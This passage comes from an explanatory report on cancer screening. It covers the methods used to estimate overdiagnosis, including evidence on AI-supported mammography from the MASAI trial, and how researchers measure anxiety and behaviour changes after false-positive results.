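The most direct method is a randomised trial in which one group is screened for several years, the control group is never screened, and the investigators keep counting cancers in both groups long after the last screen. Suppose each group has 50,000 people. During the screening years, doctors diagnose 600 cancers in the screened group, 300 of them through screening, and 480 in the control group. The investigators then follow everyone for ten more years.

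| Cancers diagnosed | Screened group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the screening years | 600 | 480 | +120 |
| In the next ten years | 400 | 460 | −60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 940 | +60 |

After screening stops, the screened group has 60 fewer diagnoses than the control group because screening had already found those cancers. Half of the original excess of 120 diagnoses was therefore lead time, and the other 60 are the estimate of overdiagnosis. Investigators who stopped counting when screening stopped would have reported all 120 as overdiagnosed.

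Researchers could report the lasting excess of 60 in at least four ways.

| Denominator | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|
| 300 cancers that screening detected | 20% |
| 600 cancers diagnosed during the screening years | 10% |
| 1,000 cancers diagnosed over the whole period | 6% |
| 50,000 people offered screening | 1.2 per 1,000 |

All four figures are correct. In *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests*, Baker (2024) prefers the first to the second. The first is useful to someone whose cancer was just detected by screening and who wants to know how likely it is to be harmless. Someone deciding whether to attend screening needs the last figure, adjusted for attendance. If only three-quarters of the group attended, the rate would be 1.6 per 1,000 people screened.

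The method works only if the control group stays unscreened. If the investigators offer everyone in the control group a screen at the end of the trial, and it finds 40 harmless cancers, the lasting excess shrinks from 60 to 20, even though screening has now overdiagnosed more people. Women in the control group can also arrange their own mammograms. In a 2009 letter, *Estimation of lead time and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues objected for this reason to an overdiagnosis estimate of 7% to 8% from a trial in Malmö, Sweden. Adjusting for mammograms in the control group raised the estimate to 24%.

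Chance is the other difficulty. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval for the lasting excess runs from about −26 to 146 cancers, or from −9% to 49% of those that screening detected. A trial of 100,000 people could therefore fail to show whether none or almost half of the screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed.

Real trials have the same problem. In *Screening for lung cancer*, Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues (2025) found only three trials that compared CT scans with no screening and followed participants for at least six years after the last scan. These trials had 11,273 participants in total. Pooling their results gave an estimate that 7% of detected lung cancers were overdiagnosed, with an interval from −10% to 24%. Overdiagnosis cannot be negative, so the results are compatible with anything from no overdiagnosis to about a quarter of detected cancers.

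Lead time explains most of the fall in the American lung trial's estimate of overdiagnosis. According to *The promises and challenges of early non‐small cell lung cancer detection*, the estimate fell from 18% to 3% with a median of six more years of follow-up. But the control group in that trial had chest X-rays, so the 3% measures only how much more overdiagnosis CT causes than X-rays do. Fernández‐Sáenz and colleagues give 1% for the same trial, probably because they divided by all the lung cancers in the CT group, not just those the scans found.

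In the Finnish part of a European trial of prostate screening, researchers waited until the difference in the cumulative number of cancers between the two groups levelled off. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults Aged 18 Years and Older* reports an excess of 2.3% after 14 years among the oldest men. Two younger groups had excesses of 15.4% and 10.3% after ten years. Longer follow-up may explain part of the difference, but the men also differed in age, and the reviewers rated all these results very uncertain.

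### Projecting a country's cancer rate

Most countries introduced breast screening without a control group, so researchers can project how many cancers would have been diagnosed without screening and subtract that from the actual number. The result depends heavily on the projection. Paci, Miccinesi and colleagues (2006) estimated in *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography after adjustment for lead time* that diagnoses in six Italian areas were rising by 1.2% a year before screening began, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 1.6%. Suppose that after 15 years of screening the rate is 35% above its starting level. That exceeds the projected rate by 20% if the underlying growth was 0.8% a year, but by only 6% if it was 1.6%.

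An error in the baseline biases the estimate of overdiagnosis in the opposite direction. Lead time also inflates the estimate for as long as new women keep entering the programme. The review *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* chose an American estimate of 31% partly because it came from more than 25 years after screening began and made "no extensive untestable assumptions". The long period does help with lead time, but nobody can test a projection of what would have happened over 25 years without screening, so the estimate is less secure than the review suggests.

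Areas without screening offer a better baseline than a purely hypothetical one. For many years, Denmark offered mammograms to only about a fifth of its population. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) compared screened and unscreened areas over 13 years of screening and the 20 years before it. Before adjustment for underlying trends, the rate of breast cancer diagnoses at ages 50 to 69 was 35% higher in the screened areas. However, 13 years is too short to eliminate the effect of lead time.

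Researchers can also look at the stage of the cancers. If screening finds dangerous tumours early, late-stage cancers should become less common as early-stage ones become more common. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis Among Asian Women* describes a more than sixfold rise in early-stage lung cancer after CT screening began, with no fall in late-stage disease, and concludes that virtually all the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. A rise that large is hard to explain any other way, though "virtually all" assumes that late-stage cancer would not have increased without the scans.

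### Subtracting lead time with a model

Researchers who cannot wait decades for the compensatory drop can estimate lead time and subtract its effect. In a typical model, a healthy person may enter a period in which a test could detect a cancer that causes no symptoms. This period, called the sojourn time, ends when symptoms appear or the person dies of something else. Many models assume that sojourn times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of symptoms appearing in the next year is the same however long the tumour has been there. Mean lead time then equals mean sojourn time, which makes the calculation much easier.

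Paci and colleagues used this approach on the first five years of screening in the six Italian areas. Diagnoses at ages 50 to 74 were 36.2% higher than projected. For each calendar year, the researchers removed the cancers found by screening. They then added back the number of screen-detected cancers, from that year or earlier, that would have caused symptoms that year. They assumed a mean sojourn time of 3.7 years for women in their fifties and 4.2 years for older women. The excess fell to 4.6%, or 3.2% without in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue.

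The low figure depends on those assumed times. In a sensitivity check, a mean of 4.8 years lowered the excess to about 3%, and a mean of 6.0 years would have removed it. Paci and colleagues considered 6.0 years unrealistically long. They did not report results for a shorter time, which would have raised the estimate.

Gøtzsche and colleagues object to this type of correction. Lead time exists only for cancers that would eventually have caused symptoms. If researchers include overdiagnosed cancers when they estimate average lead time, their estimate is too long and they subtract too much. Gøtzsche and colleagues prefer to measure the compensatory drop, which requires no assumption about average lead time. They reviewed data from the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Sweden and Norway and found that the drops among older women were small or absent.

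A method published in August 2026 shows how much this objection can matter. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (Vratanar and Pohar Perme, 2026) describes MOCCI (Minimizing Observed and Counterfactual Cancer Incidence), which compares people invited to screening with people not yet invited. Researchers first calculate the cancer rate among uninvited people by calendar year and year of age. They then choose a mathematical form for lead time, which may allow some cancers never to progress. Using a trial value for the average lead time, they move each screen-detected cancer to the later date and age at which symptoms would have revealed it, allowing for people who would have died first. This estimates the cancer rate the invited group would have had without screening. A computer adjusts the average lead time until that rate matches the uninvited group's as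 closely as possible.

Vratanar and Pohar Perme applied the method to Slovenia, which began breast screening in its central region in 2008 and reached the whole country by the start of 2019. The data included 2,894 screen-detected cancers. Assuming that every cancer would eventually progress, they estimated a mean lead time of 3.8 years. The model fitted significantly better when it allowed for cancers that never progress. It then estimated that 30% of screen-detected cancers would never have progressed and that the mean lead time of the others was 1.8 years. Another 3% would have progressed, but too slowly to cause symptoms before the woman died of something else. In total, an estimated 33% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed (95% interval 25% to 43%).

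So the assumption that every cancer progresses roughly doubled the estimated lead time. To see how that affects a correction, suppose a single round of screening finds 100 cancers and the Slovenian figures apply. Thirty of the cancers are harmless, and about 66 of the other 70 would have caused symptoms within five years. The excess at five years is therefore 34: 30 overdiagnosed cancers and 4 that would have appeared later. A researcher who assumes that all 100 would progress, with a mean lead time of 3.8 years, expects 27 of them to appear after the five years. Subtracting 27 from 34 gives an estimate of 7 overdiagnosed cancers, when the true number is 30.

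This makes the Italian estimate look too low, though it doesn't prove that the Slovenian one is right. Data ending in 2020 can't distinguish a tumour that would take 15 years to cause symptoms from one that never would. The method also assumes that invited and uninvited women would have had the same cancer rate without screening, but women in the central region may have differed from the rest. A simple count of excess incidence gave a similar answer, 36%, but MOCCI fits its lead times to the same excess, so the count doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Vratanar and Pohar Perme add that the method needs a few thousand cancers in each group and can reliably estimate only about two features of lead time at once. It could not, for example, estimate separate lead times for many types of tumour.

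### Blood tests for many cancers

Multicancer detection tests look for traces of many kinds of cancer in one blood sample. Manufacturers change these tests so quickly that a trial with 20 years of follow-up would measure overdiagnosis from an obsolete product. Baker has proposed a method that needs only two tests, a year apart, in people with a wide range of ages. The method works only for cancers that have no established screening test, because earlier screening would already have removed some of the cases.

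Consider a programme that tests people every year from 50 to 70. Baker assumes that a cancer, once detectable, stays detectable until it causes symptoms or the person dies, and that deaths from other causes before 70 are rare enough to ignore. Anyone the programme overdiagnoses would then, without screening, still have the undetected cancer at 70. The method therefore needs three quantities:

overdiagnosed share of screen-detected cancers = (F − H) / D

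Suppose a first test at age 70 detects a cancer in 8 per 1,000 people (F), and 6 per 1,000 would have a detectable cancer at 70 and later develop symptoms from it (H). Then F − H, or 2 per 1,000, are overdiagnosed. If yearly testing from 50 to 70 would detect a cancer in 40 per 1,000 (D), the 2 overdiagnosed people are 5% of those 40.

Researchers can estimate F and D from two years of testing, because people of different ages stand in for one person growing older. H is harder to estimate because it depends on the unknown sojourn time. Baker therefore plots the estimated overdiagnosis for a range of sojourn times instead of giving a single number. If overdiagnosis is low across all plausible values, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. The assumptions mostly lead to underestimates. For example, the method ignores deaths before 70 and would miss tumours that shrink away on their own.

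Baker tested the method on lung screening because there wasn't enough data to try it on multicancer tests. It indicated little overdiagnosis from CT scans or X-rays in the American lung trial, and little from X-rays in another large trial. This makes it less likely that the X-rays in the American trial's control group hid much overdiagnosis by CT. The method indicated moderate overdiagnosis in the older Mayo Lung Project, which screened men who smoked heavily with frequent X-rays and sputum tests. An earlier estimate from long follow-up of that trial was 49%, with an interval extending down to 10%.

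### Why estimates for mammography disagree

One of the lowest recent estimates comes from England. *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) compared the screening histories of 57,493 women diagnosed with breast cancer in 2010 or 2011 with those of 105,653 women of similar age from the same areas. If screening causes extra diagnoses, women with cancer should be more likely to have attended. The researchers adjusted for other differences between women who attend and those who don't, then used national cancer rates to estimate how many women were overdiagnosed. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* gives the result as 3.7% of screen-detected cancers, or three women per 1,000.

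At the other end, Gøtzsche and colleagues consider 51% more cancers than expected, including in situ cancers, the most reliable figure for organised screening. This means 51 of every 151 cancers diagnosed would be extra, which is 34%, or the "one in three" they also quote.

| Estimate | Where | Method | Overdiagnosis | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blyuss and colleagues | England | Case–control comparison | 3.7% | Screen-detected cancers |
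| Paci and colleagues | Italy | Excess minus modelled lead time | 4.6% | Cancers expected without screening |
| Vratanar and Pohar Perme | Slovenia | MOCCI | 33% | Screen-detected cancers |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | Five countries | Excess minus compensatory drop | 51% | Cancers expected without screening |

The cohort study *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* estimated that screening overdiagnosed 1.25 women for each breast cancer death it prevented by age 85. Other estimates were more favourable. A European working group estimated that screening prevented seven to nine deaths and overdiagnosed four women per 1,000 screened, and a Danish report estimated that it prevented two to three deaths for each woman overdiagnosed. So the choice of method can determine whether mammography appears to save more women than it overdiagnoses.

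Different denominators and programmes explain some of the spread, but much of it is real disagreement about lead time. The 51% estimate is probably too high because Gøtzsche and colleagues required only seven years of data after screening was fully in place, and in Duffy and Parmar's model most of the compensatory drop comes later than that. Such a drop did occur in Slovenia, where diagnoses among invited women fell below those among other women after age 70. The Italian estimate is probably too low because it assumes that every cancer would progress. Duffy and Parmar's model assumes an average lead time of 40 months. If the true average is closer to the Slovenian figure of 1.8 years, the temporary excess is smaller and disappears sooner than in their table.

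The dispute is also partly between research groups. Stephen Duffy co-authored both the low English estimate and the model. Karsten Jørgensen co-authored the 51% letter, the Danish study and *Quantification of overdiagnosis in randomised trials of cancer screening* (Voss, Krag and colleagues, 2023), which re-analysed 19 trials of screening for several cancers. Only one had a low risk of bias in every respect. After leaving out trials with serious flaws, Voss and colleagues estimated overdiagnosis at 17% to 38%, depending on the type of screening. They believe the true figures are higher because many of the trials had flaws that tend to hide overdiagnosis. That is plausible for trials whose control groups were also screened, but trials with short follow-up overstate it.

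An independent British review used three randomised trials of mammography to estimate overdiagnosis at 10% to 20%, depending on the denominator. Duffy and Parmar think even this is too high, because two of the trials counted cancers for only six years after screening ended. Still, the review's estimate is based on real control groups and seems a more reasonable starting point than the estimates at either extreme.

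More elaborate computer models also give widely different estimates. *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography*, a German modelling study, estimated that 49% to 57% of cases were overdiagnosed. American models had given 2% to 12% for breast cancer and 30% to 50% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the most common in situ breast cancer. The German researchers acknowledge that overdiagnosis is their most uncertain result because they had no valid data to check it against.

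### More cancers found with AI: the MASAI trial

When software helps to read mammograms, evaluators need to know how many more cases of overdiagnosis it causes than ordinary screening does. The best evidence so far comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that analysed 105,915 women screened in 2021 and 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

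Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000), or 29% more with AI. False positives were almost equal, at 772 and 765, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. These are very good results, but the 76 extra cancers may include overdiagnosed ones.

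Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a screening test that did not detect them, provide a partial check. If the 76 extra cancers in the AI group were about to cause symptoms, that group should have had far fewer interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed that AI was not appreciably worse, as it was designed to do, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance.

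Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The AI group also had 76 more cancers detected at screening. Over the whole two years, it had 420 cancers and the control group had 355, a difference of 65. The 95% interval for that difference, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 10 to 120.

Subtracting the published subtotals shows which types of cancer make up the 65. Luminal A cancers have a relatively good outlook, while the other invasive subtypes tend to be more aggressive.

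| Type of cancer | Difference at screening (AI minus control) | Difference in interval cancers | Difference after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | +23 | +3 | +26 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | +32 | +2 | +34 |
| Invasive, other subtypes | +21 | −16 | +5 |
| Total | +76 | −11 | +65 |

For the more aggressive subtypes, the fall in interval cancers is almost as large as the number of extra detections. We would expect this if AI found dangerous tumours a year or two early. It is the most encouraging evidence in the trial, although a difference of 16 could still be due to chance. The other two rows show no such fall. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* points out the same pattern, but suggests that the trial has settled whether AI finds dangerous cancers or harmless ones.

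The trial has not shown how many of the extra luminal A cancers would have become dangerous, because a slow-growing cancer may take well over two years to cause symptoms. Even if all of them would eventually have become dangerous, few might have appeared as interval cancers by the end of the follow-up. The 65 remaining cases therefore include an unknown mix of cancers that the next screening round would have found, that would have caused symptoms later, and that would never have caused harm.

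The trial's sensitivity figures also can't be used to estimate overdiagnosis. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. They calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of screen-detected cancers by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers, so overdiagnosed cancers increase it. If AI had found 76 additional cancers, all harmless, and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

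### Whether the extra cancers matter

Hernström and colleagues argue that many of the extra cancers were clinically relevant. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening aims to catch cancers at that stage, when treatment is easier and more successful. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive subtype, compared with six in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also interprets the extra cancers' small size and lack of spread to the lymph nodes as signs of real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis".

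The evidence on subtypes is fairly persuasive, but size and lymph nodes are poor evidence on this point. Overdiagnosed cancers are also small and rarely spread, so both explanations predict a rise in small cancers. A fall in large cancers would be more informative, but the numbers over 20 millimetres found at screening were similar, at 44 and 48. Among interval cancers, there were 38 of that size against 48, which suggests a fall but is uncertain. The tumours' grades are also less reassuring than the subtypes, because 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive.

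In situ cancers are the more obvious worry, because many would never become invasive, yet doctors usually treat them. In an interim analysis of MASAI, they made up 25% of the cancers found with AI and 19% of those found without it. The investigators agreed that this "could be concerning in terms of overdiagnosis", according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication. The gap was smaller in the full trial, at 20% against 17%. Hernström and colleagues stress that AI found no more low-grade DCIS than standard reading. Of the 21 extra cases of DCIS found with AI, 12 were high-grade and nine were intermediate. The researchers accept that the intermediate cases might add to overdiagnosis.

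Grade may be a weaker guide to overdiagnosis than this argument implies. Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, simulated the Dutch screening programme with up to 25 years of follow-up. They estimated that 24% of low-grade DCIS was overdiagnosed, compared with 18% of high-grade DCIS. Age made a bigger difference, with the share for a single mammogram rising from 2% at age 50 to 15% at age 74. These figures are far from certain, because the model assumes that 5% of DCIS disappears each year without treatment, and published estimates of DCIS overdiagnosis range from 20% to 91%. But they suggest that a high grade does not rule out overdiagnosis and that women's ages deserve as much attention as grade.

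Poelhekken and colleagues also found that estimates for DCIS level off only after about 20 years of follow-up. With two years of follow-up, as in MASAI, their model put overdiagnosis at 27% instead of 20%. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), viewed MASAI favourably but noted that it had not evaluated long-term outcomes.

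The next screening rounds could show much sooner how many of the 65 cases were only early diagnoses. Suppose two radiologists read all the women's next mammograms without AI, and find 250 cancers in the control group but only 200 in the group that previously had AI. Fifty of the 65 would then have been early diagnoses, leaving at most 15 possible overdiagnoses, and further rounds might reduce that number. This comparison would measure only the overdiagnosis that AI adds to ordinary screening. A harmless cancer that radiologists would have found two years later anyway would count as an early diagnosis, and a trial in which everyone has mammograms cannot show how much overdiagnosis mammography itself causes.

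The comparison also depends on whether AI helps read the control group's later mammograms. If it does, the software will find those women's harmless cancers too, and the gap between the groups will close whether or not the extra cancers were dangerous. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started introducing AI.

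## Measuring anxiety and changes in behaviour

Medical records rarely show distress, so evaluators mostly have to ask people about it. Their results depend heavily on which questions they ask, when they ask them and who answers.

### Why general scales miss distress about screening

Many researchers have used questionnaires that psychologists designed for other purposes, such as the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS) and the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI). *Meta-analyses of the effect of false-positive mammograms* (Salz, Richman and Brewer, 2010) compared general measures like these with questions specifically about breast cancer. It pooled 17 studies with 20,781 women, some with a false-positive mammogram and the rest with a normal result. The women answered the questions at least a month after doctors had ruled out cancer.

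| Outcome | Correlation with a false positive: questions about breast cancer | Correlation with a false positive: general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Distress | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Worry | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Depression | Not measured | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0 means women with false positives scored no higher than other women, and values between 0.1 and 0.3 are conventionally considered small. Salz and colleagues found that false positives were associated with all eight breast-cancer outcomes they examined, but with only one of the six general outcomes.

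General scales can miss anxiety about screening, largely because of how their items are worded. HADS includes the item "I have lost interest in my appearance", and another common scale has one about thinking of yourself as worthless. A woman who lies awake before every mammogram can truthfully answer no to both. General anxiety questions also tend to be about how someone feels right now, and she may feel fine on the day the questionnaire arrives.

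The general measures still provide good evidence that false positives rarely cause depression, since the zero effect they found comes from nine studies with almost 16,000 women. Researchers had improvised 19 of the 28 breast-cancer measures, usually as a single question, so a higher score shows that women worried more but not whether the worry disrupted their lives. Two of the eight outcomes, more frequent breast self-examination and a stronger belief in mammography, are not obviously harms.

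### A questionnaire built from interviews

John Brodersen, a Danish general practitioner and researcher, set out to develop a better measure. In *Measuring psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening results* (2006), he reviewed the existing scales and advised against using HADS, STAI or the General Health Questionnaire for any kind of cancer screening. He considered the Psychological Consequences Questionnaire, a 12-item form designed for mammography, the most suitable.

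In *Short-term and long-term psychosocial consequences of false positive screening mammography*, Brodersen, Thorsen and Andersen (2004) translated that form and showed it to six focus groups and 15 telephone interviewees, all of whom had had a false positive. The women found every item relevant but said the form left things out, so the researchers wrote 28 more items. The women also said their experiences after the all-clear were completely different from those during the wait, so the new questionnaire has two parts.

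The researchers then tested whether the answers of several hundred women fit the Rasch model, in which a person's answer to an item depends only on how badly affected the person is and how severe the item is. If the answers fit, the items in a scale measure one thing, so it makes sense to add up their scores.

The Consequences of Screening in Breast Cancer questionnaire has two parts. Part 1 has 29 items on anxiety, dejection, sleep, everyday behaviour, sexuality and breast self-examination. Women report, for example, whether they have felt scared or found it hard to concentrate, with answers from "not at all" to "a lot". Part 2 has 13 items on what has changed since screening, including their relationships, their sense of calm and their "existential values", such as how they think about the future.

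Researchers have since adapted the questionnaire for other screening programmes. The lung version adds questions about stigma and self-blame over smoking. In *Consequences of screening in cervical cancer*, Brodersen, Siersma and Thorsen (2018) wrote 50 new items on matters such as uncertainty about future pregnancy. In *Consequences of screening in colorectal cancer (COS-CRC)*, Malmqvist, Siersma and colleagues (2021) extended the questionnaire to bowel screening, for which they had found no adequate measure.

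Part 2 has an unusual scoring rule that counts change in either direction. A woman who enjoys life much more after her scare gets the same score as one who enjoys it much less. The developers argue that relief is no benefit if screening also caused the fear. That is a fair point when deciding whether to screen, but the rule means that a high score on part 2 does not necessarily indicate suffering.

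### Three years after a false-positive mammogram

*Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography* (Brodersen and Siersma, 2013) used the questionnaire in two Danish screening programmes. Together, the programmes tested about 30,000 women in a year and recalled 590, of whom 454 joined the study. Further tests showed that 174 of them had breast cancer and 272 had received a false positive. For each recalled woman, the researchers also invited two women screened at the same clinic on the same day, and 864 of these women with normal results took part.

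Recalled women first answered the questionnaire at the clinic, before their further tests. Everyone then received it by post 1, 6, 18 and 36 months after the final result. The table shows how much higher the average scores were than those of women with normal results. Anxiety is scored from 0 to 18 and sleep problems from 0 to 12.

| Time | Anxiety: false positive | Anxiety: breast cancer | Sleep: false positive | Sleep: breast cancer |
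|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further tests | +5.83 | +6.17 | +2.81 | +2.89 |
| 1 month | +2.39 | +5.35 | +1.31 | +3.20 |
| 6 months | +1.08 | +3.68 | +0.65 | +2.77 |
| 18 months | +0.95 | +2.38 | +0.71 | +1.99 |
| 36 months | +0.87 | +2.19 | +0.71 | +1.53 |

Before the tests, recalled women were about equally frightened whether or not their screening result proved to be a false positive. Among those with false positives, the extra anxiety fell by four-fifths within six months and then hardly changed. The gap of 0.87 at three years is equivalent to each woman moving one of her six answers almost one step, from "not at all" to "a bit".

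At three years, women with false positives had worse average scores on all 12 outcomes, and four of the differences were significant at the researchers' 1% threshold. The outcomes overlap, so worse scores on all 12 are weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. An anxious woman, for example, is also likely to sleep badly and to try to take her mind off things.

The data do not support the paper's most quoted finding, that after six months false positives had changed women's existential values as much as breast cancer had. Compared with women with normal results, the change was 1.74 points after a false positive and 2.90 after a cancer diagnosis. Brodersen and Siersma treated the two as equal because the difference between them (p = 0.015) narrowly missed their 1% significance threshold. The finding also comes from part 2, where changes for the better count too.

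A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not measure the women's anxiety before screening. A gap that stays almost constant from 6 to 36 months could be lasting harm, but it could also mean that the women with false positives were slightly more anxious all along. The researchers also did not record family history of breast cancer, and such a history might both worry a woman and make a radiologist more cautious. Other evidence favours at least some real effect. *Psychological consequences of false-positive screening mammograms in the UK*, a review of seven studies, found that distress three years later rose with the invasiveness of the follow-up. The relative risk was 1.28 after further mammography alone, with a confidence interval that included no effect, and 2.07 after a biopsy.

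The Danish researchers also surveyed women from the same screening rounds 12 to 14 years later. According to *Long term psychosocial consequences of false positive screening* (2023), women with false positives still scored worse on average on all 14 outcomes, but only the difference in existential values was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the harm lasts more than a decade.

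### Why lung screening seems less distressing

Studies of lung screening have mostly found brief distress or none. The table draws on a summary by Bonney, Brodersen and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the psychosocial consequences of screening in lung cancer questionnaire*, and includes their own Australian results.

| Study | Type of questionnaire | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American trial (NLST) | General | No clear difference between people with different scan results |
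| British trial (UKLS) | General, plus a cancer worry scale | More distress about lung cancer at first among people referred to specialists, but not later |
| Dutch-Belgian trial (NELSON) | General, plus a scale for distress about cancer | More distress two months after an unclear result, none at two years |
| Danish trial (DLCST) | Lung version of Brodersen's questionnaire | Worse scores soon after a false positive, no significant long-term effect |
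| Canadian study | General | No overall effect on quality of life, but raised anxiety in about one person in seven, persisting at 12 months |
| Australian study | Lung version of Brodersen's questionnaire | Little change after one month |

The choice of instrument probably explains the American result, but it does not explain the Danish one. The Danish trial used the same core questionnaire as the mammography study, was run in the same country and had Brodersen on its team.

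Timing does not explain the Australian result either. A month after their results, Australians with suspicious nodules still faced further scans, whereas the Danish women with false positives had known for a month that they were well, so we would expect the Australians to be more anxious. Yet among the 69 people with nodules of moderate risk, anxiety rose by only 0.45 points on a 21-point scale, and the interval included zero. The study had 33 people in the two highest risk categories, too few to say much about them.

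Differences between the populations seem more important. The Danish breast programmes recalled only about 2% of women, and 39% of the recalled women in the study whose results were known had breast cancer, so they had good reason to be frightened. In the American lung trial, almost all positive results were false, and clinicians can tell people in advance that small nodules are common and usually harmless. Lung screening also enrols heavy smokers who already know they are at risk, and 80% of the Australian participants were men.

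If this is right, researchers should not apply Danish estimates of distress per false alarm to the United States, where radiologists recall far more women and a much smaller share of those recalled have cancer. Each false alarm there may be less frightening, though many more women have one.

### When to ask, and whom

The best time for a first questionnaire is before people receive an invitation. If they first answer while nervous about a test, their later relief will look like a benefit of screening. *Measuring the psychosocial consequences of screening* (Brodersen, McKenna and colleagues, 2007) criticises a study of colonoscopy that compared people before and after the procedure and concluded that it improved their mental health. Scores had risen by two to four points, but a meaningful improvement on that scale is at least ten.

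Later questionnaires should cover the wait for a result as well as its aftermath. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015), in *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, found no significant difference in psychosocial consequences after the all-clear between Danish women who got it at the recall visit and women who waited longer, in some cases more than 120 days. But the women answered no questionnaire during the wait, so any fear they felt then would not have affected the result. Evaluators should also avoid sending questionnaires in the weeks before the next screening round. An earlier British study asked women about their distress after 35 months, just before their next invitation was due, and may have picked up worry about the coming test.

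People with normal results are a convenient but imperfect comparison group, because some of them have just been relieved of a worry that the invitation caused. A randomised control group avoids this problem. In the Danish lung trial, sleep, mood and everyday behaviour worsened in both the scanned and the unscanned group. Without the control group, researchers would have blamed the scans. But volunteers in both groups had been thinking about their risk of lung cancer, so the comparison could miss distress caused by joining the trial.

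The most distressed people may not answer at all. Staff at the Danish breast clinics reported that few recalled women refused to take part, but that the main reason for refusing was being too scared. Postal surveys can have far lower response rates. Fichtner, Maun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors for psychosocial consequences of screening for liver diseases*, sent questionnaires to 5,935 people in a German screening programme. They had hoped for 100 replies from people who had tested positive but got 21.

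Non-response can make distress look rarer than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are badly distressed. If 30% of them reply, compared with 60% of the others, 30 of the 570 replies will come from distressed people, or 5.3% instead of 10%. Analysts can give more weight to respondents who resemble those who tend to drop out, as Brodersen and Siersma did, but they need at least one earlier answer from each person. Prescriptions for sleeping pills are a cruder measure of distress, but a health service has prescription records for everyone.

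### From average scores to person-months

Suppose a programme wrongly flags 10,000 people. Between six and twelve months later, their average anxiety score is 0.3 points above the comparison group's on a scale from 0 to 18. Very different patterns could produce this seemingly negligible difference.

| Pattern | Share of people affected | Increase for each of them | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
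| Mild and widespread | 30% | 1 point | 0.3 |
| Severe and concentrated | 3% | 10 points | 0.3 |

An evaluator who reports only the average anxiety score cannot tell whether 3,000 people answered "a bit" instead of "not at all" to one question or 300 people were seriously distressed for six months. The second pattern amounts to 1,800 person-months of serious distress.

The remedy is to set a threshold for serious distress in advance and report the share of each group above it. With invented figures for a full year, the calculation looks like this:

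| Period | Flagged people above the threshold | Comparison group | Extra people distressed | Extra person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 45% | 5% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Months 2 to 6 | 15% | 5% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Months 7 to 12 | 8% | 5% | 300 | 1,800 |
| Total | | | | 10,800 |

A survey that stopped after the first month would have missed 63% of the total. That total still gives someone just above the threshold the same weight as someone in despair, and comparing it with biopsies or radiation would require a common scale.

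Studies of false positives have found a minority of people who are badly affected. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women who had received false positives 18 months after screening. Most remembered the false positive as one of many minor stresses, and they reported the same quality of life as women with normal results. But seven called it the worst thing they had ever experienced, and 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women with normal results. In a later study reported by The ASCO Post, about a third of women with false positives had lasting effects. The odds of lasting effects were three to ten times higher for women the clinic had asked to return early for another check, so it may be possible to predict who will need support.

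### What people do after a result

Some effects are easier to see in people's behaviour than in their questionnaire answers. In the Danish lung trial, people with false positives used more health care in the following years, although the questionnaires showed no significant long-term distress. Some of that extra care was presumably follow-up prompted by the false positives.

The classic example is a 1978 study of Canadian steelworkers by Brian Haynes and colleagues. After a workplace programme told men that they had high blood pressure, their absence from work rose by about five days a year, or 80%, compared with 9% in the workforce as a whole. High blood pressure seldom causes symptoms, so the label is a more likely explanation than the disease. The employer's records supplied a baseline and a comparison group without anyone having to fill in a form. The effect may differ in size today because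 the diagnosis is more familiar.

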